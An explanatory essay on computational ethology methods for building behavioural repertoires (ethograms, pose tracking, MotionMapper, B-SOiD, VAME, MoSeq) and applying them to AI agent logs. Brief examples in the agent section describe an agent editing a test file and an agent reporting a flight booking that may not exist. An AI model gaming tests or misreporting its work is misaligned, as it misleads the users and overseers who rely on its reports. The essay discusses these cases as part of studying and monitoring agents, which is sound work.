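# Building behavioural repertoires of AI agents with methods from computational ethology

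## Ethograms, behavioural units and agent records

Ethology is the biological study of animal behaviour. Computational ethology is the branch that uses cameras, computer vision and machine learning to measure what animals do. Its methods turn a recording of a moving animal into a sequence of labelled pieces, such as a turn, a pause or a spell of grooming. Researchers use that sequence to compute the animal's behavioural repertoire, meaning which pieces it uses, how often, and in what order. They compare repertoires to learn, for example, how a drug or a mutation affects a mouse's behaviour. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking one action after another. Agents also leave long records of what they did, and some researchers want to study agents by observation, as ethologists study animals.

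### The ethogram

An ethogram is a catalogue of the behaviours an animal shows, each with a definition that an observer can check by looking. The entries describe the form of a behaviour and leave out its purpose. If an animal thrusts its head towards a rival, an ethologist records "head forward" rather than "head forward threat", because "threat" is a guess about function and may be wrong. Behaviour that looks like courtship can serve another purpose, and the same movement can have different functions in different species, as tail wagging does in cats and dogs. Observers also agree more readily on where an animal's head is than on whether the animal means harm.

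Naming behaviours by their form rather than their presumed cause also allows their counts to serve as evidence about that cause. The mouse ethogram in *The Assessment of Post-Vasectomy Pain in Mice Using Behaviour* has entries such as "arch" (arching of the back), "flinch" (a small movement of the whole body) and "press" (pressing the abdomen towards the cage floor). The study assessed pain, but none of these entries mentions it, and the person scoring the videos did not know which treatment each mouse had received. If "press" had been called "pain posture", a high count could not have served as evidence of pain, because the name already assumed it.

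A definition may still be partly arbitrary. For example, the threshold in "licking the cage bars more than five times in 30 seconds" could just as well be six. But another laboratory must be able to apply the same rule and get the same answer.

A "unit" is any discrete piece of behaviour, regardless of the method used to identify it. A repertoire lists the units with the usage of each (its share of the time or of all occurrences) and a transition matrix, which gives the probability that each unit is followed by each other unit. Terminology varies between authors. For example, *Computational neuroethology*, by Datta, Anderson and colleagues, uses "ethogram" for hand-made labels from which researchers have already calculated transition probabilities.

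### What the observer writes down

Observers with a catalogue must still decide when to look and what to record, and Altmann (1974) showed in *Observational Study of Behavior* how much these choices matter. Altmann distinguishes events, which happen at an instant (the animal sits down), from states, which last (the animal is seated). A bout is one unbroken stretch of a state, from onset to end. Questions about how often a behaviour occurs concern events, while questions about how much of the day it takes up concern states.

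Measuring how long a behaviour lasts and counting how often it starts can give opposite answers. For example, asking whether male monkeys are more aggressive than females might mean asking whether males spend more of the day in aggressive behaviour, whether they start more fights, or whether aggression makes up a larger share of everything they do. A male that starts two long fights may spend more time fighting than a female that starts ten short ones, even though she starts more fights.

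Altmann reviewed seven sampling methods. Four of them cover most of what matters for automated records:

| Method | What the observer records | What Altmann recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Ad libitum | Whatever seems worth noting | Ideas for later study; rare but significant events |
| Focal-animal | Every occurrence of the chosen behaviours in one animal, or a small group, over a timed period | Rates, durations, share of time, order of behaviours |
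| One-zero | Whether a behaviour occurred at least once in each interval | Nothing |
| Instantaneous or scan | The current state of one animal, or of each animal in a group, at preset moments | Share of time, synchrony, subgroups |

Ad libitum notes favour whatever is conspicuous, and the bias can be hard to spot afterwards. Altmann's own baboon data had a midday peak in social behaviour, probably because the observers tended to take their midday break when little was happening and so recorded mostly the more active middays.

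Observers like one-zero scoring because they agree with each other when they use it, but they agree because it discards information about how often a behaviour occurred. If an infant's mother glances at it three times in an interval, an observer who saw one glance and an observer who saw all three both record a tick. Altmann concluded that "greater agreement does not guarantee more information", and this applies equally when one of the two observers is a computer. To estimate a rate from the ticks, the researcher has to assume that the behaviour occurs at random at a constant rate λ. The chance that an interval of length *t* contains no occurrence is then e^(−λt), so if *n* intervals out of *N* are empty, the estimate is λ = −ln(*n*/*N*)/*t*. If 37 out of 100 one-minute intervals are empty, the estimate is about one occurrence a minute. The estimate is too low for behaviour that comes in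 bursts.

### From hand scoring to pose tracking

Video lets an observer replay a scene, which removes some of these problems, but annotating it takes a long time. The review *Big behavior* estimates that annotating every frame of a one-hour video with high confidence takes 22 person-hours. It also cites a study in which experienced raters, scoring 13 behaviours, needed an hour for every five minutes of film. *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis* gives a lower figure for scoring social behaviour, at three to four times the length of the video. The figures differ because scoring takes longer when there are more behaviours to score or when they must be timed more exactly. Scorers' attention also drifts over long recordings, and it is unclear how far laboratories agree on when a behaviour starts or stops.

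Most studies of mice in an open arena reported what software could already measure, namely the distance an animal moved and the time it spent in the centre. These measures treat the animal as a single point. Pereira, Shaevitz and Murthy (2020), in *Quantifying behavior to understand the brain*, note that a moving point cannot show grooming, rearing or the coordination of limbs. A researcher needs the animal's pose to study those, meaning the position of many body parts at once. Each tracked part, such as the nose or the tail base, is called a keypoint and has coordinates in every video frame.

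To set up pose tracking, a person marks the body parts by hand in some frames. A neural network then learns to produce, for each part, a map of the image that is brightest where the part is most likely to be, and the software takes the brightest pixel as the keypoint. The obstacle used to be the number of examples needed, since the standard collections for tracking people held tens of thousands of labelled images. *Markerless tracking of user-defined features with deep learning* (Mathis, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepLabCut, a program that needs far fewer. It starts from a network that has already learned to recognise objects in a huge collection of ordinary photographs, which leaves much less to learn from the labelled frames of mice.

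Their main test used 1,080 frames of mice following a scent trail. When one person labelled the same frames twice, the two sets of marks differed by 2.69 pixels on average. After training on 80% of the frames, the network located the snout and tail base in the remaining frames with about the same accuracy. With about 100 training frames, its average error stayed under five pixels, roughly the size of the snout in the low-resolution camera's images.

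SLEAP, a later program, can track several animals at once. According to *SLEAP*, the paper that introduced it, the program runs at more than 800 frames per second, fast enough to adjust an experiment while it is running. In a fruit-fly study, *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data*, researchers labelled 482 frames by hand and used SLEAP to track more than 500 million, or about one labelled frame for every million tracked.

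*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis* (Takahashi and Azechi, 2026) describes how tracking software still loses body parts or swaps the identities of two animals when they touch or hide one another. Studies of social behaviour are often about these moments. Any behavioural unit that an algorithm later finds in them may be a recurring tracking error.

### Labels chosen in advance and labels found in the data

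Keypoints are coordinates, so behaviour still has to be identified from them. *Toward a science of computational ethology* (Anderson and Perona, 2014) set out the programme of computational ethology, which aims to automate both the measurement and the analysis of animal behaviour. Tracking covers the measurement. The analysis begins with segmentation, which divides a continuous record into labelled stretches and can be done in two broad ways.

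In supervised labelling, the researcher chooses the behaviours first. With JAABA, for example, the researcher marks video clips that show chasing, and the software trains a classifier to find chasing everywhere else. *DeepEthogram, a machine learning pipeline for supervised behavior classification from raw pixels* (2021) describes software that assigns the researcher's labels to each frame directly from the image, without using keypoints. The labels have a known meaning, but the classifier cannot report a behaviour that nobody put on the list, and it learns any errors in the examples. *The quest to develop automated systems for monitoring animal behavior* argues that most developers of such tools have no training in ethology and often draw up no formal ethogram.

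In unsupervised discovery, the researcher supplies no labels. An algorithm searches the data for recurring patterns, and people then inspect the results and name them if they can. Three techniques are the most common.

Dimensionality reduction replaces many measurements with a few that carry nearly the same information. Drawing the curved centreline of a crawling worm takes tens of coordinates, but neighbouring points on the worm move together. Datta and colleagues describe how a standard method, principal component analysis, finds a few basic body shapes that can be combined to reproduce almost any posture, using three numbers for the amount of each shape. The method keeps the directions in which the data vary most, but these are not necessarily the ones that matter, since a small twitch may be more informative to a biologist than a large bend.

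Clustering sorts data points into groups whose members lie close together. If each moment of a recording is a point on a map, with similar movements near each other, then movements that the animal repeats in much the same form produce dense patches. A clustering algorithm draws borders around these patches, and each patch becomes a behavioural unit. Many algorithms also draw borders where the points thin out gradually and a border has no obvious place.

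A clustering algorithm of this kind pays no attention to the order in which the dots appeared. The hidden Markov model does. It treats the animal as being, at each video frame *t*, in one of a fixed number of hidden states *z*ₜ, for instance walking or grooming. The camera does not see the state, only the pose *x*ₜ that goes with it. The model needs a transition matrix, which gives the chance of each state given the state before it, and a description of the poses that each state tends to produce. Together they assign a probability to any whole sequence of states and poses:

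P(*z*, *x*) = P(*z*₁) × ∏ P(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) × ∏ P(*x*ₜ | *z*ₜ)

A fitting procedure adjusts both parts of the model to make the recorded poses as probable as possible, then finds the sequence of states that best accounts for the recording. If one frame in the middle of a long groom looks a little like walking, the model will usually still label it grooming, because two switches in quick succession are improbable. The transition matrix also determines how long units last. A state with a 0.9 chance of continuing from one frame to the next lasts ten frames on average, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. MoSeq, a widely used program for finding brief recurring movements in mice, builds on this kind of model.

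Unsupervised methods still depend on human decisions. Datta and colleagues point out that with every method, the experimenter chooses which features to measure, the timescale, and how finely to split behaviour into parts. For example, the same footage can correctly be described as a mouse moving its limbs to turn when played in slow motion, or as a mouse escaping when played on fast-forward.

### AI agents and their records

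Most of these agents are built on large language models, which are neural networks that take in and produce text. By itself, a model can only write. To act, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools, such as a web search or a command line. The simplest definition of an agent, from Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation*, is a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes again.

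A step is one model output together with the tool calls it makes. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in a run, including the messages, the reasoning text and the results returned. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent might open the file, run the test, edit the file, run the test again and report success. A researcher can give each step in this trajectory an action label ("read", "test", "edit") and obtain a sequence much like the one that a pose tracker and a hidden Markov model produce for a mouse.

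The ethologist's rule about form and purpose also applies to agents. Anyone can check the entry "edits the test file" against the log, but "cheats" is a judgement about why the agent made the edit, and it might have done so because the test was wrong. The log is also limited as evidence of what happened in the world. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

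In Altmann's terms, a full trajectory resembles a focal-animal record because it covers one individual without gaps. It is also already divided into steps, so nothing like pose tracking is needed. But the harness sets the step boundaries, so a step may contain several distinct actions, and a recognisable activity, such as looking for the cause of a fault, may span thirty steps.

In 2019, before today's agents, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues called for a science of "machine behaviour" that would study AI systems by empirical observation. They borrowed a framework from Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, who asked four questions about any behaviour. OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency* applies these questions to machines: what mechanism produces the behaviour, how it develops as the machine takes in information from its environment, what consequences make such machines more or less common,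 and how past environments and human decisions shaped it.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They want researchers to observe agents systematically, intervene to test hypotheses, and use theory to interpret the results. They argue for watching the whole agent because conduct such as negotiation or deception rarely comes from the model alone. It also depends on memory, tools, other agents and the history of the interaction, so an account of the network's internals would leave much of it unexplained. They regard the earlier proposals as largely conceptual. Much of their own evidence on individual agents, though, comes from set tests such as economic games and psychological experiments, which show how a model responds to a chosen problem. An ethologist would also want to observe what the agent does in its ordinary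 activity.

Long agent logs make it possible in principle to build a behavioural repertoire for an AI agent. Whether this is worth doing depends on two questions. The first is whether the units that an algorithm finds in a record exist in the animal or agent, or come from the algorithm and its settings. The second is whether departures from a repertoire recorded during normal behaviour will reveal conduct that someone should investigate.

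## Finding behaviours by clustering features of movement

A clustering algorithm groups the moments of a recording using a description of how the animal is moving at each one. Each description has to cover a short stretch of time, because a fly with a raised leg in a single video frame may be walking or cleaning itself. Clustering methods differ in how they describe a moment and how they draw borders between groups, and both choices affect which behavioural units they find.

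### From fly video to 1,250 numbers

Berman, Choi and colleagues (2014) introduced the method now known as MotionMapper in *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies*. Biologists usually take for granted that most of what an animal does consists of stereotyped actions, which are movements repeated in nearly the same form across occasions and individuals. Berman, Choi and colleagues wanted to test this assumption. Scoring flies against a list of named behaviours cannot test it, because the list presupposes it.

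One method treats a fly's behaviour as a path through a space in which each point stands for a way of moving. The path stays near one place while the fly keeps doing the same thing. An action counts as stereotyped if the path repeatedly pauses at its place in the space, while quick movement through the space means that the fly's behaviour is non-stereotyped.

The team filmed 59 male and 51 female flies, one at a time, for an hour each at 100 frames per second, which gave about 40 million frames. The flies walked under a clear dome two millimetres high, which kept them from flying. Software cut the fly out of each frame, centred it, turned it to face a standard direction and scaled it to a standard size, so the later steps use the fly's movements without regard to its location.

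Berman and colleagues used whole images of the fly instead of tracking keypoints, because a fly's legs hide one another too often. Each aligned image has 200 × 200 pixels, or 40,000 numbers. Principal component analysis reduced these to 50 numbers, one for each postural mode, and the 50 modes together account for about 93% of the variation. To choose how many modes to keep, the researchers shuffled the data so that only chance correlations remained, then kept the modes that were stronger than the strongest mode in the shuffled data. The film of a fly becomes 50 time series, one for each mode.

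The next step measures how strongly and how fast each line oscillates around each moment. A wavelet is a short burst of oscillation at one frequency. The software slides it along the line and records how well the two match. It uses 25 frequencies from 1 to 50 hertz (cycles per second), each about 18% higher than the one before. Fifty hertz is the highest frequency that a camera taking 100 frames per second can capture. Low-frequency wavelets last longer than high-frequency ones, so the method doesn't need a single window length to suit both a leg flick and a slow wing stroke. With 50 modes and 25 frequencies, each moment *t* has 1,250 numbers, *S*(*k*, *f*; *t*), where *k* is the mode and *f* the frequency.

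These numbers measure the size of the oscillation but not its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle. Two moments in the same run therefore get nearly the same description, even if different legs are forward. Earlier methods looked for repeated stretches of movement and had to line them up in time, which is difficult when several limbs move at different speeds.

To compare two moments, the method first divides each of the 1,250 numbers by their total:

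Ŝ(*k*, *f*; *t*) = *S*(*k*, *f*; *t*) / ∑ *S*(*k*′, *f*′; *t*)

The sum runs over all modes and frequencies, so the new numbers add up to one and can serve as a probability distribution. The distance between two moments is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

*D*(*t*₁‖*t*₂) = ∑ Ŝ(*k*, *f*; *t*₁) × log₂[Ŝ(*k*, *f*; *t*₁) / Ŝ(*k*, *f*; *t*₂)]

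Suppose each moment had only two shares, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first moment and 0.25 and 0.75 for the second. The distance from the first to the second is 0.5 × log₂(2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.667), or about 0.21 bits. The distance from the second to the first is about 0.19 bits, so the measure is not quite symmetrical. Two moments with identical shares are at distance zero, even if one movement is much more vigorous than the other. The researchers wanted this because a wavelet's match fades in and out at the edges of a bout, which would otherwise make the start of a groom look different from its middle.

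### A map with 122 regions

A technique called t-SNE then places the moments on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. It first turns distances into probabilities. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between moments *i* and *j*, the chance of stepping from *i* to *j* in a random walk through the data is:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)² / 2σᵢ²) / ∑ exp(−*d*(*i*, *m*)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here the sum runs over every other moment *m*. The width σᵢ adapts to each moment so that the walk effectively has about 32 neighbours it could step to. t-SNE also calculates probabilities for the points on the map, but with a different formula, which makes the similarity of two points a distance Δ apart proportional to 1/(1 + Δ²). It then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

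The memory needed to build the map grows with the square of the number of points, so the researchers built it from 35,000 moments, roughly 600 from each male. They then placed each remaining moment, including all those from females, where its neighbours on the map best matched its neighbours in the data.

To find units on the map, they replaced each point with a small, smooth hill and added the hills up, which produced a landscape with peaks where the flies spent a lot of time. A watershed algorithm then divided the landscape into one region per peak by assigning each spot to the peak that a climber would reach by always walking uphill. The male flies' map had 122 regions.

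The number of units, 122, was not set in advance, but it still depends on choices such as the width of the hills. Wider hills would merge neighbouring peaks and give fewer regions, while narrower ones would split them. The method requires a unit to last at least 0.05 seconds and sets no upper limit.

### Stereotyped about half the time

The path across the map alternated between pauses, which lasted from 0.05 to nearly 25 seconds, and quick moves. Berman and colleagues found that speeds along the path fell into two groups, whose typical values differed by a factor of almost 100. The slow group contained about 45% of all time points and was concentrated around the peaks, while the fast points were spread more evenly. The researchers concluded that flies perform stereotyped actions only about half the time.

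The watershed assigns every point on the map to a region, so a program can use the regions to label every frame, but about half of those labels would cover moments when the fly was passing through a region. Some of these moments are probably switches between two actions. A slow wavelet spans movement from both sides of a switch, so its description of that moment mixes the two actions.

Video from the pauses in one region showed the same recognisable action each time, such as running or cleaning the front legs. Neighbouring regions held similar actions, including several gaits that differed in speed. Most regions were also shared across individuals, with 104 of the 122 each visited by more than 50 of the 59 males. The other 18 took up less than 3% of all activity.

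The team then returned from the map to the 50 original lines. In 5,483 bouts of fast running, the lines traced a regular cycle with a clear peak at 12.9 hertz, close to earlier measurements of how fast flies step. Many other regions also held cyclic movements. Because the description did not include phase, these cycles are evidence that moments in one region belong to the same movement rather than merely sharing some summary numbers.

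Females walked and ran more than males and rested less. A smaller difference, which nobody had been looking for, was that males often added a kick of the middle leg when they groomed the left wing, and females did not. Counting how often the flies groomed would miss this, as would measuring the rhythm of grooming, which was about the same in both sexes. Berman and colleagues had no correct set of labels to check the regions against, so they offer such differences as evidence that the regions are meaningful. They caution that further work must show whether the differences matter to flies outside the experiment.

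MotionMapper suits flies better than mice. It relies on the strength of oscillations and captures less of the repertoire at low frequencies, where mice make more of their movements (Luxem, Mocellin and colleagues, 2022, *Identifying behavioral structure from deep variational embeddings of animal motion*). A fly's legs and wings also stick out from its body, while a mouse's paws are often underneath it.

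### How a flat map can exaggerate gaps

No flat map can preserve all the distances among points that each have 1,250 coordinates. Berman and colleagues chose t-SNE because it keeps near neighbours together and lets the longer distances change. Its formulas also stretch moderate differences into large ones. Suppose that moment A has 10% of the greatest possible similarity to moment B, and 1% to moment C. By the formula for the data, C is about 1.4 times as far from A as B is. If the map reproduced the same similarities exactly, C would be about 3.3 times as far away. A slight thinning of the data between two kinds of movement can therefore become a wide gap on the map, where the watershed algorithm then places a border.

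The adaptive width σᵢ gives each moment about the same number of neighbours, whether the data around it are crowded or sparse. The size of an island on the map is therefore a poor guide to how variable a behaviour is.

The researchers checked whether two dimensions were too few. A three-dimensional version had a very similar structure and reduced the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities only from 3.3 bits to 2.9. But both versions came from t-SNE, so comparing them cannot reveal a distortion they share. The pause-and-move result is open to the same doubt because its speeds were measured on the map. If t-SNE had stretched the space between two gaits, a fly that changed smoothly from one to the other would seem to jump. The 12.9-hertz running cycle is safer evidence because the researchers measured it on the original lines.

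A watershed also draws borders where the data have no gaps. *Quantitative and systematic behavioral profiling reveals social complexity in eusocial naked mole-rats* summarised each animal's day in 23 numbers, such as the time it spent resting or in the nest, then divided a map of 3,060 of these daily profiles by smoothing and watershed. The paper described only one of the seven resulting clusters as clearly distinct and the other six as gradational, a difference that the cluster labels alone don't show.

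That map came from UMAP, a newer technique that also works from near neighbours. Mlost, Dawli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior*, warn that UMAP may make individual data points look more alike than they are. When the points within groups bunch together, the groups look more separate, just as they do when the gaps between them widen.

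### B-SOiD

B-SOiD starts from keypoints and is much faster. In *B-SOiD, an open-source unsupervised algorithm for identification and fast prediction of behaviors*, Hsu and Yttri (2021) filmed mice from below and tracked the snout, the four paws and the base of the tail. For each of the 15 pairs of points, the program calculates the distance between the points and the change in the pair's angle. It also calculates how far each point has moved, which brings the total to 36 features.

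It calculates the features over windows of 100 milliseconds. At 60 frames per second, a paw's movement between frames is about as large as the tracker's jitter, and a longer window makes the movement easier to distinguish from the jitter.

B-SOiD then uses UMAP to reduce the 36 features to as many dimensions as principal component analysis needs to account for 70% of the variation, which was 11 for recordings of six mice. This many dimensions can preserve the real distances better than a two-dimensional map. Hsu and Yttri also prefer UMAP to t-SNE because, they argue, it preserves long distances better. However, their settings base the map on 60 neighbours per moment and let points sit directly on top of one another, which helps a clustering algorithm but also makes groups look tighter.

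The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions separated by sparse ones. The user does not have to specify the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm can leave points in sparse regions unassigned. The user sets a minimum cluster size, which is the main control over the number of units. With a lower minimum, for example, the program can divide a rat's reach for food into its component movements.

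In the last step, B-SOiD trains a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the cluster from the original 36 features. The forest can then label new recordings without repeating the slow steps. On moments held back from training, its labels matched the clusters more than 90% of the time. This shows that the forest has learned the clusters, but it could learn badly drawn clusters just as well. The forest also assigns every frame to a behaviour, even when the mouse is doing nothing in particular, whereas MotionMapper can treat such moments as non-stereotyped.

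Windows of 100 milliseconds blur the start and end of each action. B-SOiD therefore labels the video repeatedly, starting one frame later each time, and interleaves the results. For a 200-frame-per-second recording, it does this 20 times. This improves the timing of switches between behaviours but leaves the overall distribution of durations much the same. Hsu and Yttri discarded bouts shorter than three frames in some of their analyses, but the program has no minimum duration and no rule that favours staying in one behaviour.

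The program found 11 units in the movements of the six mice. Three of them were washing the face, grooming the head and licking the body, which biologists had distinguished decades earlier but nobody had described to the program. But the list also depends on the camera angle. When Hsu and Yttri filmed one session from above and below at once, the program found only eight units in the view from above. High and low rearing became one unit, and the types of grooming were harder to tell apart because the paws were hard to see.

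B-SOiD typically fails by merging behaviours that its features do not separate. In the comparison by Mlost and colleagues, one of its clusters was clearly rearing, but another mixed rearing with other behaviour. Lost keypoints can also affect the clusters. When the tracker has low confidence in a point, B-SOiD keeps the last reliable position, so the point appears to stand still. If the camera loses sight of a mouse's snout whenever it rears, the frozen snout becomes part of the pattern for rearing. This helps B-SOiD recognise rearing, but a recurring tracking error can create a cluster in the same way.

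### Behavioural flow analysis

von Ziegler, Roessler and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of behavioral flow resolves latent phenotypes*, describe each video frame in more detail and group the frames more simply. They track 13 points on a mouse from above and calculate 41 features, including distances, angles, accelerations, the areas between points and the distance to the edge of the arena. They then add the same features for the 15 frames before and the 15 after. With 41 features over 31 frames, each moment has 1,271 numbers.

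The grouping uses *k*-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the data. It assigns each moment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its moments, and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. It always returns *k* clusters, even if the data have no gaps, and it works best when the clusters are compact and round.

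The researchers first set *k* to about 70, using a rule from earlier work. They made 100 clusters and counted how many of the largest they needed to cover 95% of the frames. Then they tried values from 10 to 100 on socially stressed mice and unstressed controls. Twenty-five clusters gave the most statistical power to detect a real difference between the two groups. In a different test, where mice could move between a light and a dark box, the best number was 50. *GrimACE*, a study of automated pain assessment in mice, used ten. These numbers suit particular comparisons and are not estimates of how many behaviours a mouse has.

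The length of the 31-frame window, a little over a second at ordinary video speeds, affects how long the units are, but changing it made little difference to statistical power. The software then replaces each label with the most common one within five frames on either side, which removes most units that last only a few frames.

Unlike MotionMapper's wavelet amplitudes, the 1,271 numbers preserve the order of events within the window. The numbers for a mouse going up therefore differ from those for a mouse coming down, and *k*-means tends to put the two in different clusters. In the 25-cluster version, one cluster contained the starts of rears against the wall and another contained the ends. This separation may be useful, but counting the clusters would count one behaviour twice.

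Clustering can also split a behaviour by where it happens, because the features include the distance to the edge of the arena. Of the 70 clusters, only four differed between stressed and unstressed mice after correction for the number of tests. These were moving into the centre of the arena, crossing it, turning in it and leaving it. Each of these clusters combines a movement with a location, and von Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that many of the others are hard to interpret.

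A neural network trained to reproduce the clusters keeps the units the same from one experiment to the next, but a different arena, camera angle or frame rate requires a new clustering. The method then compares groups of animals by all the transitions between their units at once, which is what its name refers to.

### VAME

People chose the features used in B-SOiD and behavioural flow analysis, whereas VAME, from Luxem and colleagues, trains a neural network to produce them. The researchers filmed mice from below at 60 frames per second, tracked six points on each mouse and rotated each frame so that the mouse always faced the same way. The rotation made two of the twelve coordinates constant, so they removed those two and kept ten numbers per frame. They then cut the recordings into half-second windows of 30 frames, each containing 300 numbers.

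The network is recurrent, which means that it processes a window frame by frame and carries forward a summary of what came before. One part, the encoder, compresses the 300 numbers into 30. A second part tries to reconstruct the window from those 30 numbers, and a third tries to predict the next 15 frames. Training reduces the sum of three quantities:

Total loss = reconstruction error + prediction error + *L*(KL)

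The last term is another Kullback-Leibler divergence. It penalises the encoder when its outputs differ too much from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which makes similar movements more likely to get similar descriptions. Networks with this kind of penalty are called variational autoencoders. The prediction term trains the encoder to capture in the 30 numbers where a movement is heading as well as what it looks like.

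A hidden Markov model then divides the sequence of descriptions into units. The window length and the model's transition matrix both affect how long the units last.

The user has to choose the number of units. Luxem and colleagues first fitted a model with 100 states, found that 50 of them each took up more than 1% of the frames, and fitted the model again with 50. In a 25-minute recording, 1% is 15 seconds. In the second fit, a behaviour that takes up less time than that may end up in the same unit as another behaviour. The 95% rule in behavioural flow analysis also sets aside the smallest clusters, so neither rule suits a search for rare behaviour.

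VAME keeps the phase of a movement, so it divides a walk into several units that follow one another through each stride. To recover broader categories, the researchers merged units step by step, starting with pairs that often followed each other and took up little time. They cut the resulting tree at a level that gave nine groups, such as walking, turning and rearing. Whether "walking" is one unit or several therefore depends on where the user cuts the tree.

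The network typically fails by learning the tracker's errors along with the animal's movements. Luxem and colleagues warn that units become inconsistent when the tracker swaps two keypoints, and that strong noise can lead the network to ignore the behaviour. Mlost and colleagues used ordinary video from above at 25 frames per second, so 30 frames lasted 1.2 seconds instead of half a second. Of the 40 units that VAME found, nine occurred too rarely to compare between three normal mice, and they suspected that jittering keypoints caused some of the units.

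The same set-up gave 12 units with B-SOiD and 25 with behavioural flow analysis. The researchers had chosen the number of units for behavioural flow analysis, as they had for VAME. The median unit lasted 0.44 seconds with B-SOiD, 0.46 with VAME and 0.68 with behavioural flow analysis.

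## Finding syllables with switching models of movement

MoSeq, short for Motion Sequencing, is based on the hypothesis that a mouse is always performing one of a limited set of brief movements, or syllables, and that each syllable has its own rule for how posture changes from one frame to the next. The program expresses this hypothesis as a model that could have generated the recording, and searches for the version of the model that best explains it. A border between two syllables falls where one rule stops predicting the posture well and another begins to.

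The original program needs a depth camera. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later version that works on keypoints from ordinary video. Both use the same model of how posture changes.

### A rule of movement for each syllable

In a basic hidden Markov model, each hidden state has a typical pose. This suits a pause but not a rear, because a rearing mouse passes through many poses on its way up and the model would need several states to cover them. MoSeq instead gives each state a rule for getting from the last few poses to the next one:

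*x*ₜ = *A*ᵢ × (*x*ₜ₋₃, *x*ₜ₋₂, *x*ₜ₋₁) + *b*ᵢ + *e*ₜ, where *i* = *z*ₜ

Here *z*ₜ is the syllable at frame *t*, and *x*ₜ is the pose, a list of *M* numbers that usually comes from principal component analysis. The brackets hold the previous three poses, joined into one list of 3*M* numbers. The matrix *A*ᵢ contains the weights that turn this list into a prediction of the new pose, and *b*ᵢ is a fixed list of *M* numbers that the rule adds at every frame. The term *e*ₜ is a random error with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Another matrix, *Q*ᵢ, sets the size of the errors and the correlations between them. Statisticians call this kind of equation autoregressive because it predicts a series from its own past.

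Suppose the pose were a single number, the height of the mouse's back, and each rule predicted it from the previous frame alone. The rule for a pause might be "same height as before" and the rule for rising might be "half a centimetre higher than before". If the heights in six frames are 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.6, 5.1 and 5.6 centimetres, the pause rule predicts the first three well and the rising rule predicts the rest, so the border between the two syllables falls after the third frame. A mouse coming down also passes through 5.1 centimetres, but a different rule fits that movement.

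The second equation gives the order of the syllables:

P(*z*ₜ₊₁ = *j* | *z*ₜ = *i*) = πᵢⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the transition matrix entry in the row for the current syllable, *i*, and the column for the next, *j*. The two equations together define an autoregressive hidden Markov model.

If πᵢᵢ, the chance of staying in syllable *i* for another frame, is *p*, the syllable's mean duration is 1/(1 − *p*) frames. At 30 frames per second, a mean of 400 milliseconds is 12 frames, so *p* = 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. Individual durations vary widely around this mean. About 8% of syllables would last a single frame, and about 12% would last more than 24. The median is shorter than the mean. For a median of 12 frames, *p* must be about 0.944, which makes the mean nearly 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds.

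The model labels every frame with exactly one syllable. Datta, whose laboratory developed MoSeq, gives the example in *Q&A* (2019) of a mouse that chews gum while walking. MoSeq would find a "walking and chewing gum" syllable, separate from walking and from chewing.

### How many syllables there are, and how long they last

MoSeq infers the number of syllables from the data, so the user does not have to specify it. The model starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible transition matrices before it has processed any data. The prior comes from *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2011), which used it to work out who was speaking at each moment of a recorded meeting without knowing how many people were in the room.

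It is based on the Dirichlet process, a rule for sorting observations into groups. After *n* observations, the next one joins an existing group of size *n*ₖ with probability *n*ₖ/(*n* + γ) and starts a new group with probability γ/(*n* + γ). Large groups therefore tend to grow, and new groups become rarer but never stop appearing. With γ = 10, the rule produces about 47 groups on average from 1,000 observations and about 70 from 10,000. The number of syllables MoSeq finds also rises with the amount of data, but more and more slowly.

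A hidden Markov model needs a separate row of transition probabilities for each syllable. If every row came from its own Dirichlet process, every row would also invent its own syllables. The hierarchical version prevents this with a shared list, β, of how common each syllable is overall. Each row is then a variation on that list:

β ~ Dir(γ/*N*, …, γ/*N*)

πᵢ ~ Dir(αβ₁, …, αβᵢ + κ, …, αβ_N)

Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to one. The number α controls how closely the rows follow the shared list. *N* is the maximum number of syllables. Setting a maximum makes the calculation practical, but it should be well above the number needed to describe the data. Weinreb and colleagues set it to 100.

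The remaining symbol, κ, is the stickiness. Fox and colleagues found that without it, the model tended to split one speaker into several redundant states and switch rapidly among them. Nothing in the ordinary prior distinguishes staying in a state from moving to another. Adding κ to the *i*th entry of row *i* makes staying more likely, and the expected chance of staying becomes:

E(πᵢᵢ) = (αβᵢ + κ) / (α + κ)

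If α is 100, as in keypoint-MoSeq, and a syllable makes up 1% of the shared list, then a κ of 1,090 gives the value of 0.92 from the earlier example.

In practice κ often has to be far larger, because the program in effect adds κ imaginary frames, in which the animal stayed in the same syllable, to the real ones. Suppose the program has assigned 10,000 frames to a syllable but leaves it after three frames on average. With κ = 1,090, its estimate of the chance of staying rises only from 0.67 to about 0.7, while with κ = 1,000,000 it rises to more than 0.99. The same κ has less effect in a larger dataset.

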